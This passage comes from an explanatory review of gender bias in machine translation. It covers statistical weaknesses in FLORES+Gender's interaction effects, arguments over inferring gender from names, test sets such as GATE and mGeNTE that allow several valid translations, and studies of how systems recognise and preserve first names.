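When a sentence contains several gendered people, all the significant effects are in this direction. At the 0.05 level, HiTZ MT has an interaction effect of 0.84 chrF++ points when translating from Spanish, and of 2.27 chrF++ points and 4.53 TER points when translating from English. At the weaker 0.1 level, Itzuli also has a significant effect from Spanish (1.59 TER points), as does the larger Llama model from English (1.57 chrF++ points).

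Names have opposite effects in the two source languages. They favour women in two systems translating from Spanish, Elia (interaction effects of −1.00 in chrF++ and −2.43 in TER) and NLLB (−1.44 in chrF++). They favour men in four systems translating from English: the larger Latxa model (1.87 in chrF++), DeepSeek (4.23 in TER), Batua (3.30 in TER) and Itzuli (2.38 in TER). Only the TER results for DeepSeek and Elia are significant at the 0.05 level.

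The unmarked masculine gives the most consistent results. The interaction effect in chrF++ is 1.88 points for NLLB, 1.19 for Elia and 1.05 for Itzuli, all significant at the 0.05 level. The effect in TER is also significant for NLLB (2.05 points) and Elia (1.89 points).

Murillo and colleagues describe the last three systems as doing better on sentences with unmarked masculine forms than on their feminine counterparts. For NLLB, this is barely true. Its overall gap from Spanish is −0.49, in favour of feminine sentences. If a share s of the sentences has a feature, the overall gap is G and the interaction effect is I, the two separate gaps are:

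Gap with the feature = G + (1 − s) × I

Gap without the feature = G − s × I

For NLLB and the unmarked masculine, s is 0.60 and I is 1.88:

With: −0.49 + 0.40 × 1.88 = 0.26

Without: −0.49 − 0.60 × 1.88 = −1.62

NLLB's results are almost the same for both genders when the original has an unmarked masculine. The interaction effect is large because NLLB does better on feminine versions of the other sentences. The same calculation for Elia and Itzuli gives a more even split.

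| System, from Spanish | Overall gap | Interaction effect | Gap with unmarked masculine | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | −0.49 | 1.88 | 0.26 | −1.62 |
| Elia | 0.17 | 1.19 | 0.65 | −0.54 |
| Itzuli | 0.22 | 1.05 | 0.64 | −0.41 |

The last two columns are approximate because chrF++, like BLEU, is not a plain average over sentences.

Even so, this is the best example of what labels can show. In the overall figures, Elia and Itzuli look fair and NLLB leans slightly towards women. With the labels, each of the three seems to have gaps in opposite directions that partly cancel out.

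### How many of these effects could be luck

Fifteen systems, two scores and five combinations of language and feature make 150 tests. If no feature had any effect on any gap, about 15 of them would still be significant at the 0.1 level, and 7 or 8 at the 0.05 level. The paper's results contain 17 that are significant at the 0.1 level and 10 at the 0.05 level.

The table breaks these down. Its counts and averages come from adding up the individual results from Murillo and colleagues, who don't provide either. Each row covers 30 tests, so chance alone would put about 3 in the 0.1 column and 1.5 in the 0.05 column.

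| Language and feature | Significant at 0.1 | Of these, at 0.05 | Average interaction effect, chrF++ | Systems with a positive effect, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, several people | 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 8 of 15 |
| Spanish, names | 3 | 1 | −0.35 | 4 of 15 |
| Spanish, unmarked masculine | 5 | 5 | 0.45 | 12 of 15 |
| English, several people | 3 | 2 | 1.07 | 13 of 15 |
| English, names | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 10 of 15 |
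| All | 17 | 10 | | |

Without the unmarked masculine, 120 tests remain. Twelve are significant at the 0.1 level, the number expected by chance, and five at the 0.05 level, one fewer than expected. Some of these effects may be real, but chance alone could explain the counts. The paper does not show that DeepSeek handles men's names better or that Elia handles women's names better.

HiTZ MT is a partial exception. Three of its four tests on sentences with several people are significant at the 0.05 level, and they involve two separate models, one for each source language, so the result deserves a retest. But with 15 systems and several features, at least one system was likely to have a striking run of results by chance.

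The unmarked masculine stands out, with five results at the 0.05 level where chance would give 1.5. The five aren't independent, because they come from three systems, two of which count twice since chrF++ and TER score the same translations. Counting only chrF++, three of 15 systems reach the 0.05 level. If the systems were independent, three or more would do so by chance about 4% of the time. But this could have happened in any of the five rows, and the probability of it happening by chance in at least one is about 17%.

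The systems aren't independent either, since they all translated the same sentences. This doesn't change the average number of significant results that chance produces, but it makes the number vary more, because a few odd pairs can make the results significant for several systems at once, or for none. The probability of a lucky row is therefore probably higher than 17%. A standard correction for 150 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0003 for each. The paper marks interaction effects only at the 0.1 and 0.05 levels, so readers can't tell whether any would pass. It also doesn't describe how the team adapted the randomisation test to interaction effects, which need a different kind of shuffle.

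The results for the unmarked masculine are suggestive and a good reason to look again with more data. Murillo and colleagues suggest that masculine forms do better because they are more frequent in Spanish text. It is also plausible that systems drop the extra word for "women" or know the original sentences from training. The published scores fit all three explanations.

Sentences with several people in English are the other candidate. Their average interaction effect, 1.07 points, is the largest in the table, and 13 of the 15 systems show an effect in the same direction. But the label covers only 45 sentences, so a handful of them could produce the whole pattern. Murillo and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable because both sets are small.

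### When labels overlap

Each interaction effect compares sentences that have a feature with all those that lack it, and the two groups may differ in other ways too. In Spanish, a sentence with a name is usually about a particular person, while one with an unmarked masculine is about people in general, so the two labels probably occur together less often than they would by chance. If so, part of the effect of one will show up as an effect of the other, with the opposite sign.

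A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose that no Spanish sentence has both labels. Of the 292 sentences without names, 218 then contain an unmarked masculine, or 74.7%, and none of the sentences with names do. Now suppose that names make no difference at all and only the unmarked masculine affects the gap. The label for names would still show an interaction effect, equal to −0.747 times the one for the unmarked masculine:

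NLLB: −0.747 × 1.88 = −1.40 (measured: −1.44)

Elia: −0.747 × 1.19 = −0.89 (measured: −1.00)

These are the two systems that appeared to favour women's names, and the unmarked masculine could explain almost all of both results. Names explain the unmarked-masculine effect less well. If only names mattered, they could produce an apparent effect of at most 0.71 points in NLLB, well below the measured 1.88. The real overlap is surely not zero, which would weaken the unmarked-masculine explanation, but the calculation still makes the finding about names in Spanish doubtful.

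NLLB's results also show how much an interaction effect depends on the sentences used for comparison. Splitting NLLB's overall gaps by the label for names gives nearly the same gap for sentences with names from Spanish (about −1.65 points) and from English (−1.60). In sentences without names, the gap is close to zero from Spanish and about −1.41 from English. The interaction effects therefore differ greatly, at −1.44 from Spanish and −0.19 from English. Someone looking only at these effects would conclude that names matter in one language and not in the other. Publishing the separate gaps alongside each interaction effect would prevent this misunderstanding.

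### A joint analysis and a larger test

A regression that includes all three labels at once could separate their effects. It starts from the difference D between the masculine and feminine scores for each pair of sentences:

D = a + b × (several people) + c × (name) + d × (unmarked masculine) + error

Each label is 1 if the sentence has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient d estimates how much an unmarked masculine changes the gap among sentences that are alike on the other two labels, and c does the same for names. If the unmarked masculine fully explains the names result in Spanish, c should be near zero. The constant a estimates the gap in sentences with none of the three features, which is close to what an exclusion-based test like MT-GenEval is designed to measure.

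A reader could mistake a for the average gap. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recommends coding the two values of each feature as −0.5 and 0.5 instead. Then a describes a balanced population, in which half the cases have each feature. If 60% of a test's sentences have one feature and 20% have another, neither coding makes a the overall gap, so papers should report the overall gap separately.

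The regression needs a score for each sentence, which chrF++ can provide, though it is less stable for single sentences than for a whole set. An analysis of all 15 systems together would also need a term for each pair of sentences, so that one odd pair counts as one piece of evidence instead of 15. Further terms could address two of the rival explanations by recording which version is the original and whether the Basque reference contains an extra word for "women".

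More detailed labels would also help. FLORES+Gender records that a sentence mentions several gendered people or groups, but the label doesn't distinguish two men from a man and a woman. *ConGA*, a set of annotation guidelines for translation from English into Italian, gives each person a number and a gender: masculine, feminine or ambiguous. In the sentence about the accident, the driver would be M1 and the photographer M2, and making the driver a woman would change the labels to F1 and M2. An analysis could then compare mixed-gender sentences with those in which everyone has the same gender. *ConGA* generally marks names as ambiguous, unless they belong to well-known public figures whose gender the annotators can verify. Under that rule, some of the pairs in FLORES+Gender would have no clear gender in either version.

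Detecting interaction effects takes many sentences, and no analysis can make up for a shortage of them. As the Columbia post explains, when half the cases have the feature, an interaction effect has twice the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of an overall effect. If the interaction effect is also half as large as the overall effect, detecting it equally well takes 16 times as much data. The factor of 16 doesn't apply to FLORES+Gender, because many interaction effects there are larger than the overall gaps. But the standard error is still twice that of the overall effect when half the sentences have the feature, and 2.5 times when only 20% do.

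*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that a typical translation test of 2,000 sentences has about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of 1 BLEU point between two systems. FLORES+Gender has less than a fifth as many Spanish pairs and is used to detect smaller differences. Its one advantage is that a single system's translations of two nearly identical sentences should differ less than two systems' translations of the same sentence.

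Batua's result gives a rough idea of how much more data the test needs. Its overall gap of 0.43 points from Spanish was significant at the 0.05 level, so the standard error was probably no more than 0.22. For the unmarked masculine, the standard error of the interaction effect would be about twice that, or 0.45, which is as large as the average interaction effect in the table. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the test would need a standard error of about 0.16. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, so this would take about eight times as many pairs, or 2,900.

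Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find, because only the overestimates are large enough to be significant. In the Columbia post's example, a study has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction effect, and the significant estimates are on average more than three times the true value. NLLB's 1.88 points may well be too high for the same reason. Murillo and colleagues already searched all 1,012 FLORES+ sentences for gendered references, so a larger test would have to draw on other texts.

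## The case that many of these sentences have no single right translation

Measuring a gender gap requires deciding which gender is correct in each test sentence. In FLORES+Gender, a sentence about Cristina counts as feminine and its copy about Cristian as masculine, even if the name is the only gender cue. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, argue that such decisions often have no basis in the source. For example, "Taylor is an engineer" gives no basis for choosing between the German *Ingenieur* (masculine) and *Ingenieurin* (feminine), so marking either one wrong would be arbitrary. They want systems to offer both versions or avoid gendered words, and they want tests to measure how well systems do this.

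### What names and pronouns leave open

Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. James can be a first name or a surname, and some people, especially non-binary people, choose a name because it doesn't suggest a gender. Even a full name may not show a person's gender, since the actor Taylor Lautner and his wife are both called Taylor Lautner. Wang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a system should go by the name when a sentence has no other gender cue. Saunders and Olsen compare this to assuming that a mechanic is a man because most mechanics are.

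They also doubt that many pronouns clearly refer to one person. "The nurse finished his work" seems to be about a male nurse, but if the sentence before it was "The technician left early", the nurse may be a woman who finished the technician's work. Similarly, "her" in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" could refer to a patient. Some reflexive pronouns are less ambiguous. In "The nurse introduced himself", "himself" can only refer to the nurse.

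This argument is stronger for sentences from a film or a debate than for invented ones. Saunders and Olsen concede that the nurse is clearly a man if the sentence stands alone, and a test sentence usually does. Running text can also leave it unclear who a name refers to. In the subtitle "You're asking me to kill my son, Ruth", Ruth could be the son or the person being spoken to.

### How common the problem is

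Saunders and Olsen searched for names in two large collections of translated text, OpenSubtitles (film and television subtitles) and Europarl (debates of the European Parliament). Their program looked for capitalised words in the English that appear unchanged in the translation. For each corpus and language, they then checked by hand 100 sentences in which the program had found a name and 100 in which it hadn't.

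The precision column shows the share of finds that were people's names. It is low for Europarl because the program also picked up countries and organisations. The corrected column uses both hand checks to remove the false finds and add the names the program missed. The last column counts sentences with a form of "he" or "she".

| Corpus and target language | Name found, % | Precision, % | Name, corrected, % | "He" or "she", % |
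|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSubtitles, French | 42.8 | 81 | 34.7 | 14.8 |
| OpenSubtitles, German | 13.2 | 80 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| OpenSubtitles, Spanish | 18.6 | 75 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Europarl, French | 32.7 | 22 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Europarl, German | 27.0 | 33 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Europarl, Spanish | 19.3 | 41 | 7.9 | 3.6 |

Names clearly outnumber these pronouns in Europarl and the French subtitles, but not in the German and Spanish subtitles. Saunders and Olsen write that names are more common in all six cases, even allowing for precision. Correcting for precision alone, however, leaves the German subtitles with names in 10.6% of sentences and pronouns in 11.3%, and the Spanish subtitles tied at 14%. Adding the missed names puts names ahead by two or three points, which is too little to rely on when the corrections come from samples of 100.

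A name matters to a translator only if a gendered word in the target language refers to the same person. Among sentences with a likely name and a gendered word near it in the translation, 82% to 94% had no "he" or "she" in the English. In hand checks, though, the gendered word plausibly referred to the named person in only 20% to 32% of these. Multiplying the shares suggests that a translator must choose a named person's gender without a pronoun to go by in roughly 1.3% (German subtitles) to 6.5% (French subtitles) of sentences.

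The Europarl estimates of 4% to 6% are probably too high, because the search for gender cues covered pronouns but not titles such as Mr and Mrs, which members of the Parliament often use for each other. Still, a few percent is a lot of sentences for a system that translates millions.

The other 70% to 80% matter because they train a system on names that appear next to gendered words unrelated to the person. In the French subtitles, masculine words accompany "John" only 2.2 times as often as feminine ones, so a system could learn a weak or misleading association even for a very common man's name.

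### Objections to inferring gender from names

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly against using names to infer people's gender or race. It accepts that most societies give boys and girls different names, which makes a name better evidence of gender than a job is. But nobody can know how often the inference fails without asking the people concerned, and an error rate from one population doesn't carry over to another. The paper cites a study of nearly 20,000 people who had written social science articles and reported their own gender and race. Tools that guess these from names had overall error rates of 4.6% to 86%, and up to 100% for some groups. The range covers both gender and race, so it doesn't show how often a first name misleads about gender alone.

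Dropping the unclear names would skew the sample by removing many Chinese people, because many Chinese names lose their association with a gender when written in the Latin alphabet. Keeping these names and assigning each one its majority gender is no better. If 60% of the people with a name are women, labelling them all as women is wrong for the other 40%.

The ethical objections start from those errors. Calling someone by the wrong gender can hurt them, and the errors affect some groups more than others. A tool that labels every unfamiliar name as male is right only about the men who have such names. A tool with two gender categories is wrong about nearly every non-binary person.

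Gautam and colleagues accept studies of what a model associates with a name and, just barely, experiments with imaginary people. They rule out drawing conclusions about real people's identities from their names. They also distinguish showing that a model links Marius with "he" from declaring that it should.

On these terms, swapping Cristina for Cristian in FLORES+Gender is still a legitimate experiment. Saunders and Olsen suggest testing how a translation responds to a different name, and because FLORES+Gender compares overall quality, nobody needs to know anyone's gender to run the test. But the result is a gap in translation quality between two sets of names, and presenting it as a gap between men and women requires inferring gender from names, which Gautam and colleagues reject.

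### One sentence, four translations

If the source leaves a person's gender open, a test can list every translation that fits. *GATE* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023) does this for translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian. Linguists at Microsoft collected about 2,000 sentences per language, each with at least one person whose gender is ambiguous, and wrote a translation for every combination of masculine and feminine. A sentence with N such people has 2^N translations, which differ only in the words that show gender.

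N is the number of people, not the number of nouns. "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer" mentions two occupations but only one person, the speaker, so it needs only two Spanish versions: *Prefiero ser enfermera que abogada* and *Prefiero ser enfermero que abogado*. In March 2023, Google Translate offered two versions of this sentence but changed only the gender of "lawyer", leaving "nurse" feminine in both.

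*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The secretary was angry with the boss." The sentence doesn't show either person's gender, so it has four translations, one for each combination of genders.

| Secretary | Boss | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | *El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe* |
| Man | Woman | *El secretario estaba enojado con la jefa* |
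| Woman | Man | *La secretaria estaba enojada con el jefe* |
| Woman | Woman | *La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa* |

The Spanish wording depends on gender in three places: *el secretario* or *la secretaria*, *enojado* or *enojada* ("angry"), and *el jefe* or *la jefa*. Making each choice independently would give eight sentences, four of them ungrammatical, such as *El secretario estaba enojada con el jefe*. Garg and colleagues, at Apple, therefore link each choice to a person. "Angry" describes the secretary, so its form must match the secretary's gender, while the boss's form can change independently.

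One system was trained to write a single translation that includes both the masculine and feminine forms wherever they differ, and to link each pair of forms to the person it describes. An app could then show one switch per person instead of a list of every possible translation. That list doubles in length with each person added, so a sentence about three people would need eight translations but only three switches. Earlier systems offered only an all-masculine and an all-feminine version, which is half of the valid translations for two people and a quarter for three.

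For testing, Garg and colleagues combined GATE with MT-GenEval, whose designers had meant to exclude people of ambiguous gender. Annotators found that about half of MT-GenEval's source sentences still contained at least one such person, unlabelled. The share is that high partly because Garg and colleagues count anyone whose gender is unspecified in the English, even the "I" in "I am going to the market", which has no gendered form in Spanish. But in 67% to 88% of the combined test's sentences with an ambiguous entity, depending on the language, translation required choosing a gendered form. MT-GenEval therefore probably still contains many people with no single correct gender.

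Offering both forms also changes what a gap in BLEU measures. Garg and colleagues scored an ordinary system's output against an all-masculine and an all-feminine reference, and the two scores differed by 5.3 to 12.5 points. For their own system, they compared the masculine forms with the masculine reference and the feminine forms with the feminine one, and the difference fell to between 0.8 and 3.2 points. These figures describe systems from 2024, not current ones. Most of the drop follows from the method, because a system that supplies both forms has one to match each reference. The remaining difference includes cases where the system should have offered a choice and didn't.

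### When the source does state the gender

Treating every person as ambiguous would miss real mistakes, so a test of this kind must also check that a system preserves the genders stated in the source. *GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024) includes this check in a test of translation from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian into English. It also adds gender-neutral versions with "they", so a source text with N ambiguous entities has up to 3^N translations.

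Two Turkish sentences can both be translated as "He asked his sister if she would visit", but they differ in how many other translations are valid. The first uses *kardeş*, which means a brother or a sister, so both people's genders are ambiguous and there are nine valid translations in total. The second uses *kız kardeş*, which can only mean a sister, so it has three, one for each way of referring to the person asking. The test also has 264 to 502 sentences per language in which the source states every gender that the English shows, so the system must not change anything.

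Rarrick and colleagues don't treat names as gender cues. For a Turkish sentence saying that Beyza could not finish dinner, they accept "her", "his" and "their", though they note that Beyza is typically a woman's name. Depending on the language, 12% to 23% of the sentences refer by name to someone whose gender is treated as ambiguous. GATE has the same rule but makes an exception for well-known public figures such as Barack Obama. The rule goes back to gENder-IT, an English-to-Italian test from 2021. According to *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024), gENder-IT tags each relevant word as female, male or ambiguous and numbers the people these words refer to.

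The case seems weaker for pronouns. In GATE's sentence "I heard the thief insult his interlocutor", Rarrick and colleagues take "his" as proof that the thief is a man. Saunders and Olsen would presumably object that "his" might refer to someone mentioned earlier. But if test designers always accepted that objection, hardly any third-person sentence would have a definite gender, and the tests could no longer detect a system that ignores pronouns. It seems better to go by the natural reading of an isolated sentence, even though the label will occasionally be wrong.

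### Gender-neutral references

A translation can also avoid choosing a gender. GeNTE, a test of translation from English into Italian, has 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament, each with an ordinary gendered reference translation and a gender-neutral one. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) extended it to Spanish, German and Greek as mGeNTE. Half of the English sentences state a gender, which the translation should keep, and the rest should be translated neutrally. For "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law", the gendered Italian reference has *I pensionati* and a neutral one has *Le persone in pensione* ("retired people").

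A sentence can have many gender-neutral translations. When three translators worked independently on the same 200 sentences, their neutral wordings were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. A test that compares wording with a reference translation would therefore mark many good translations as wrong. Savoldi and colleagues instead had the language model GPT-4o judge the output and instructed it to ignore names as gender cues. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 92% of 1,000 translations.

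The five open models tested, all from 2024 and now out of date, were good at recognising whether a sentence stated a gender. But they often used gendered words to translate sentences they had labelled neutral. Recognising an ambiguous source and translating it neutrally are separate skills, and a test that measured only the first would have made these models look better than they were.

Neutral wording can be clumsy or change the meaning. One of the Spanish references for the pensioners begins *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, "There are pensioners who are in favour", which is a weaker claim than the English. Sometimes no neutral word is in common use. English has "nibling" for a niece or nephew, but few people use it, so GATE X-E has no neutral version of sentences that need it. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023), an earlier version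 of the GATE X-E paper, lets the annotators decide whether a neutral noun sounds natural.

The best reply is for tests to accept neutral wording without always requiring it. Savoldi and colleagues say they don't intend their neutral forms as a rule for everyone, but mGeNTE still counts a gendered translation of an ambiguous sentence as wrong. GATE X-E is more flexible because it includes masculine and feminine versions as well as neutral ones.

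mGeNTE doesn't avoid exclusion altogether, either. Where a sentence mentioned people who needed different forms, such as a woman and someone of unstated gender, the team edited it so that everyone needed the same one. It cannot show whether a system can keep one person feminine and make another neutral.

### The person behind the name

Saunders and Olsen raise a good objection to their own position. Citing the philosopher Saul Kripke, they point out that a name refers to a particular person, real or fictional, whereas "a doctor" may refer to nobody in particular. A writer who mentions Beyza usually knows who Beyza is. If Beyza is a woman, "Beyza wasn't able to finish his dinner" is false, and no test should score it as a good translation merely because the Turkish pronoun is neutral.

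The reply is that a right translation exists, but the system can't identify it from the sentence alone because it lacks information the writer has. A test can supply that information, for example by including the preceding sentences, or accept every translation that fits.

However, a test that accepts any single valid translation can give careful and careless systems the same score. Suppose that 95 of 100 people with a certain name are women. A system that always chose feminine forms would be wrong about five people, and one that chose at random would be wrong about 50 on average. A system that offered both versions would let the reader get all 100 right. All three would get full marks. The scoring therefore has to reward offering a choice, as Garg and colleagues do by counting how often a system gives alternatives where they are needed. Otherwise, a test of ambiguity is worse at distinguishing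 careful systems from careless ones than the tests it is meant to replace.

Many uses allow only one translation. A subtitle has space for one line, and an interpreting app can speak only one sentence at a time. Garg and colleagues argue that users should be able to choose, but they measure whether the alternatives are correct, not whether people want them. They also needed a single translation when they ran their system on FLORES, which has only one reference per sentence. Wherever there was a choice of forms, they kept the one to which the model assigned a higher probability, which brings back the preferences it learned from its training data.

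As long as systems have to produce one translation, tests need a way to judge it. Any of the four Spanish versions of a single sentence about a secretary and a boss is acceptable. If a system translates 100 such sentences and makes every boss a man, no individual translation is wrong, so only a count across the whole set would reveal the pattern.

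## Whether a first name tells a translator someone's gender

Most English speakers would take "Gloria is the developer of the company" to be about a woman. Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) that a translation system should do the same when nothing else in the sentence shows Gloria's gender. A German translation has to use either the masculine *Entwickler* or the feminine *Entwicklerin*. They expect a system that keeps using masculine forms for women to cause widespread offence. They concede that guessing gender from names can never be perfect, and suggest linking systems to a database of real people and their pronouns.

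Saunders and Olsen's objection that a name is not a gender is about how a test should score translations. Both sides still need to know whether systems pick up the association between names and genders, and why they do so less well for women.

### A test with 400 names

Wang's team collected 30 sentences with a gap for a name, such as "___ was the driver of the bus last night". Only 28 are different, because two appear twice in the published list. The team filled the gap with 200 first names and 200 full names, half men's and half women's. They then translated the sentences into German and French and checked the gender of one noun in each, such as "driver" in the example.

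Some systems always translated "teacher" as the feminine *Lehrerin*. With such a noun, every woman's name counts as a success and every man's name as a failure, even if the system ignores names. Nouns that always come out masculine have the opposite effect. If 10 of the 30 nouns did so, they would add 33 points to the accuracy gap between men's and women's names. Wang and colleagues therefore first tested each sentence with "he" and "she" in place of the name, and dropped it if the noun came out in the same gender both times. In the remaining sentences, a system that writes *Entwickler* for Gloria can write *Entwicklerin* for "she", so the error comes from how it handles the name. The drawback is that the test leaves out the nouns with the most rigid stereotypes.

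The first names come from US birth records. A name qualified if one gender had it more than three times as often as the other and the difference was over 100 births. The team then drew 100 names at random from the 1,000 most common for each gender.

The table shows seven of the eight German systems. The online systems are Google Translate, Bing Translator and Amazon's service, but the paper doesn't show which is which. All the results date from 2022 and describe the systems as they were then. The last column is an estimate calculated from the two first-name columns.

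| System, English to German | Men's first names, % right | Women's first names, % right | Women's full names, % right | First names recognised, % (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online A | 98 | 84 | 86 | 82 |
| Online B | 99 | 84 | 86 | 83 |
| Online C | 99 | 58 | 70 | 57 |
| Research model, 2019 | 99 | 67 | 81 | 66 |
| Model trained on 5.9 million sentences | 95 | 26 | 51 | 21 |
| Research model of an older design, 2017 | 98 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
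| Model trained on 210,000 sentences | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every German system did better on women's names when given full names instead of first names alone. Wang and colleagues write that all models did, but their French figures include one tie and two systems that did better with first names. They also report that the smallest gap between men's and women's names was 13.7 points, but one French system got 96% of men's first names right and 89% of women's, a gap of 7 points.

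### Recognition and the masculine default

A system can score 100% on men's names without recognising any of them, as the smallest model shows. It used the masculine for everyone. The two accuracies together say more than either alone. Let r be the share of names whose gender a system recognises, and m the probability that it chooses the masculine for the rest. Then:

Accuracy on men's names = r + (1 − r) × m

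Accuracy on women's names = r + (1 − r) × (1 − m)

Adding the two lines gives 1 + r, so r is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. Subtracting them gives the accuracy gap:

G = (1 − r) × (2m − 1)

For Online A, r is 0.98 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.82, and m is 0.89. In the other six rows, m is between 0.94 and 1. All seven systems therefore had a strong masculine default, and the better ones did better because they recognised more names. A system with the same r that chose at random for unfamiliar names would have no gap but would make just as many mistakes.

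The calculation assumes that men's and women's names are equally easy to recognise. If women's names are harder to recognise, r is too high for women and too low for men. Testing a version of each sentence with only a surname would measure m directly, without this assumption.

### Men in the list of women

The full names come from a large collection of web text, and the team assigned each one a gender by looking up the first name in the US birth records. As a result, the published list of women includes at least ten men, among them the racing driver Niki Lauda, the film director Akira Kurosawa, the writer Jean Cocteau and the politicians Robin Cook and Bertie Ahern. Jean, for example, is mostly a woman's name in the United States but a man's name in France.

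A system that correctly treated those ten as men could score at most 90% on the women's list. The best scores were 86% in German and 89% in French. If those systems used masculine forms for all ten men, they got 96% and 99% of the actual women right, and most of their apparent gap on full names came from the men on the list. The weaker systems' gaps are far too large to explain this way, and the explanation doesn't apply to the first names, which don't belong to anyone in particular.

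The three-to-one threshold is also a problem because a name given to 310 girls and 100 boys would qualify as a woman's name, even though nearly a quarter of the people who have it are men. Other information in the sentence, such as the person's job, can easily outweigh the evidence from such a name. If nine in ten people in a job are men, and the name and the job are independent evidence, the odds that the person is a woman are 3 × 1/9, or one to three. With a name that is 99% female, they are 99 × 1/9, or eleven to one. Tests should therefore use names that are given almost entirely to one gender. Otherwise, a system that relies on job stereotypes may be guessing correctly when the test marks it wrong.

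### Rare names and word pieces

Wang's team also retrained three of their models with a method called SwitchEntity. During training, it repeatedly replaced each person's name with a random name of the same gender, so that rare names appeared about as often as common ones. It added no sentences about women. For the model trained on 5.9 million sentences, accuracy on women's full names rose from 51% to 79%, while accuracy on men's fell from 96% to 93%. By the formula above, the share of names recognised rose from 47% to 72%, and BLEU barely changed.

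This is good evidence that rarity caused much of the gap in that model, since the balance between masculine and feminine sentences stayed the same. In the smallest German model, reshuffling the names raised accuracy on women's names only from 1% to 15%, because the model had so few sentences about women to learn from.

Language models and translation systems also tend to split rare names into several pieces. They break text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which may include a common name whole. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) looked at 5,748 first names from US voter records and found that men's names and White people's names were more often single pieces. A difference in how a system handles men's and women's names could therefore be partly due to whether the names are split.

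To separate the two, they sorted 686 names into groups by gender, ethnicity and number of pieces, and put them into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words. When the person was called Nichelle, for example, the model chose a wrong answer containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. They then used a simple program to predict from this record which of two groups a name belonged to. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the groups were indistinguishable.

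For the language model BERT, the program was right nearly 100% of the time for most pairs of groups, including pairs that differed only in the number of word pieces and pairs that differed only in gender or ethnicity. So word pieces matter, but they don't account for the effect of gender. Results for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were similar but weaker.

An and Rudinger did not test translation, and their models are old. Near-perfect separation means that a difference is consistent, but it may still be small. They also did not match the groups for how common the names were, so part of the effect of word pieces may be an effect of rarity.

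### Names across countries and decades

A system can also get a person's gender wrong when the name is familiar, because the name's gender depends on where and when the person was born. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could label first names from birth records in the United States, France and the Canadian province of Alberta as male, female or neutral. The paper counted a name as neutral in a given year if at least 10% of the babies given it were girls and at least 10% were boys. In the US records, Victory was a boy's name in 1933, a girl's name in 2000 and neutral in 2016.

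On the US names, GPT-3.5 correctly classified 92% of the male names, 97% of the female ones and 16% of the neutral ones. Claude 3 Haiku did similarly, getting 30% of the neutral names right. When the prompt included the year of birth, Haiku's score on neutral names dropped to 7%, so it wasn't using the year to work out how a name's gender had changed. Llama 2, by contrast, called almost every name neutral.

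These models are now obsolete, and You and colleagues did not test translation either. Still, GPT-3.5 recognised women's names slightly more often than men's. If a similar language model favoured men when translating, it would more likely be failing to use the gender a name indicates than failing to recognise women's names, at least for names in US records.

More recent models are more likely to answer that a name's gender is unknown. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 10,000 Chinese first names in the Latin alphabet, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. Haiku answered "Unknown" for 92% of the names and Gemini for 72%. When the models did choose a gender, it matched the name's majority gender 85% of the time for Haiku and 88% for Gemini.

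Caution is reasonable here, because even a program that knew the majority gender of every name in the sample would be wrong about 20% of the people. Part of the difficulty is that transliteration loses gender cues, which *The Legibility Gap* (2026) also describes. These cues may be available to a system translating from Chinese, but not to one translating the same person's name from English into Spanish.

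These experiments allowed "Unknown" as an answer. A translator who has to write *ingeniero* or *ingeniera* ("engineer") doesn't have that option, so a model that is uncertain may default to the masculine. *ProText* (2026) suggests that models often assign a gender when they write. When language models rewrote texts, they misgendered people more often with names, titles and family terms than with occupations, and a typical error was adding "he" or "she" where the original had neither.

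Nobody seems to have repeated the German and French test with a current language model. The nearest recent work is FLORES+Gender, which compares overall quality and left the effect of names unclear. This is a guess, but a repeat would probably find a smaller gap than in 2022, because newer models recognize far more names and, according to *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, instruction tuning weakens the masculine default.

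### When the name itself comes out wrong

A name may be the only sign of gender that a translation into Basque or English keeps, so a garbled name can matter more than a wrong ending. Sandoval, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Rose by Any Other Name would not Smell as Sweet*, measured how often translation preserves names. They put 934 New York baby names, each strongly associated with one gender and one of four ethnic groups, into 16 English sentences. Three systems translated the sentences into Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Chinese and then back into English. A name counted as preserved if its spelling was unchanged.

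Between 70% and 78% of names passed, depending on the system. "Journee is a British poet" came back from Spanish as "Girls are a British poet", and "Miracle is a software engineer" became a sentence about "the miracle".

The paper reports odds, which are easy to misread, so the table converts its estimates into approximate percentages of names translated correctly. The paper's statement that Black women's names "will be mistranslated about 41% more frequently" refers to 41% lower odds of a correct translation.

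| Group | Boys' names, % | Girls' names, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79.7 | 78.3 | 1.4 |
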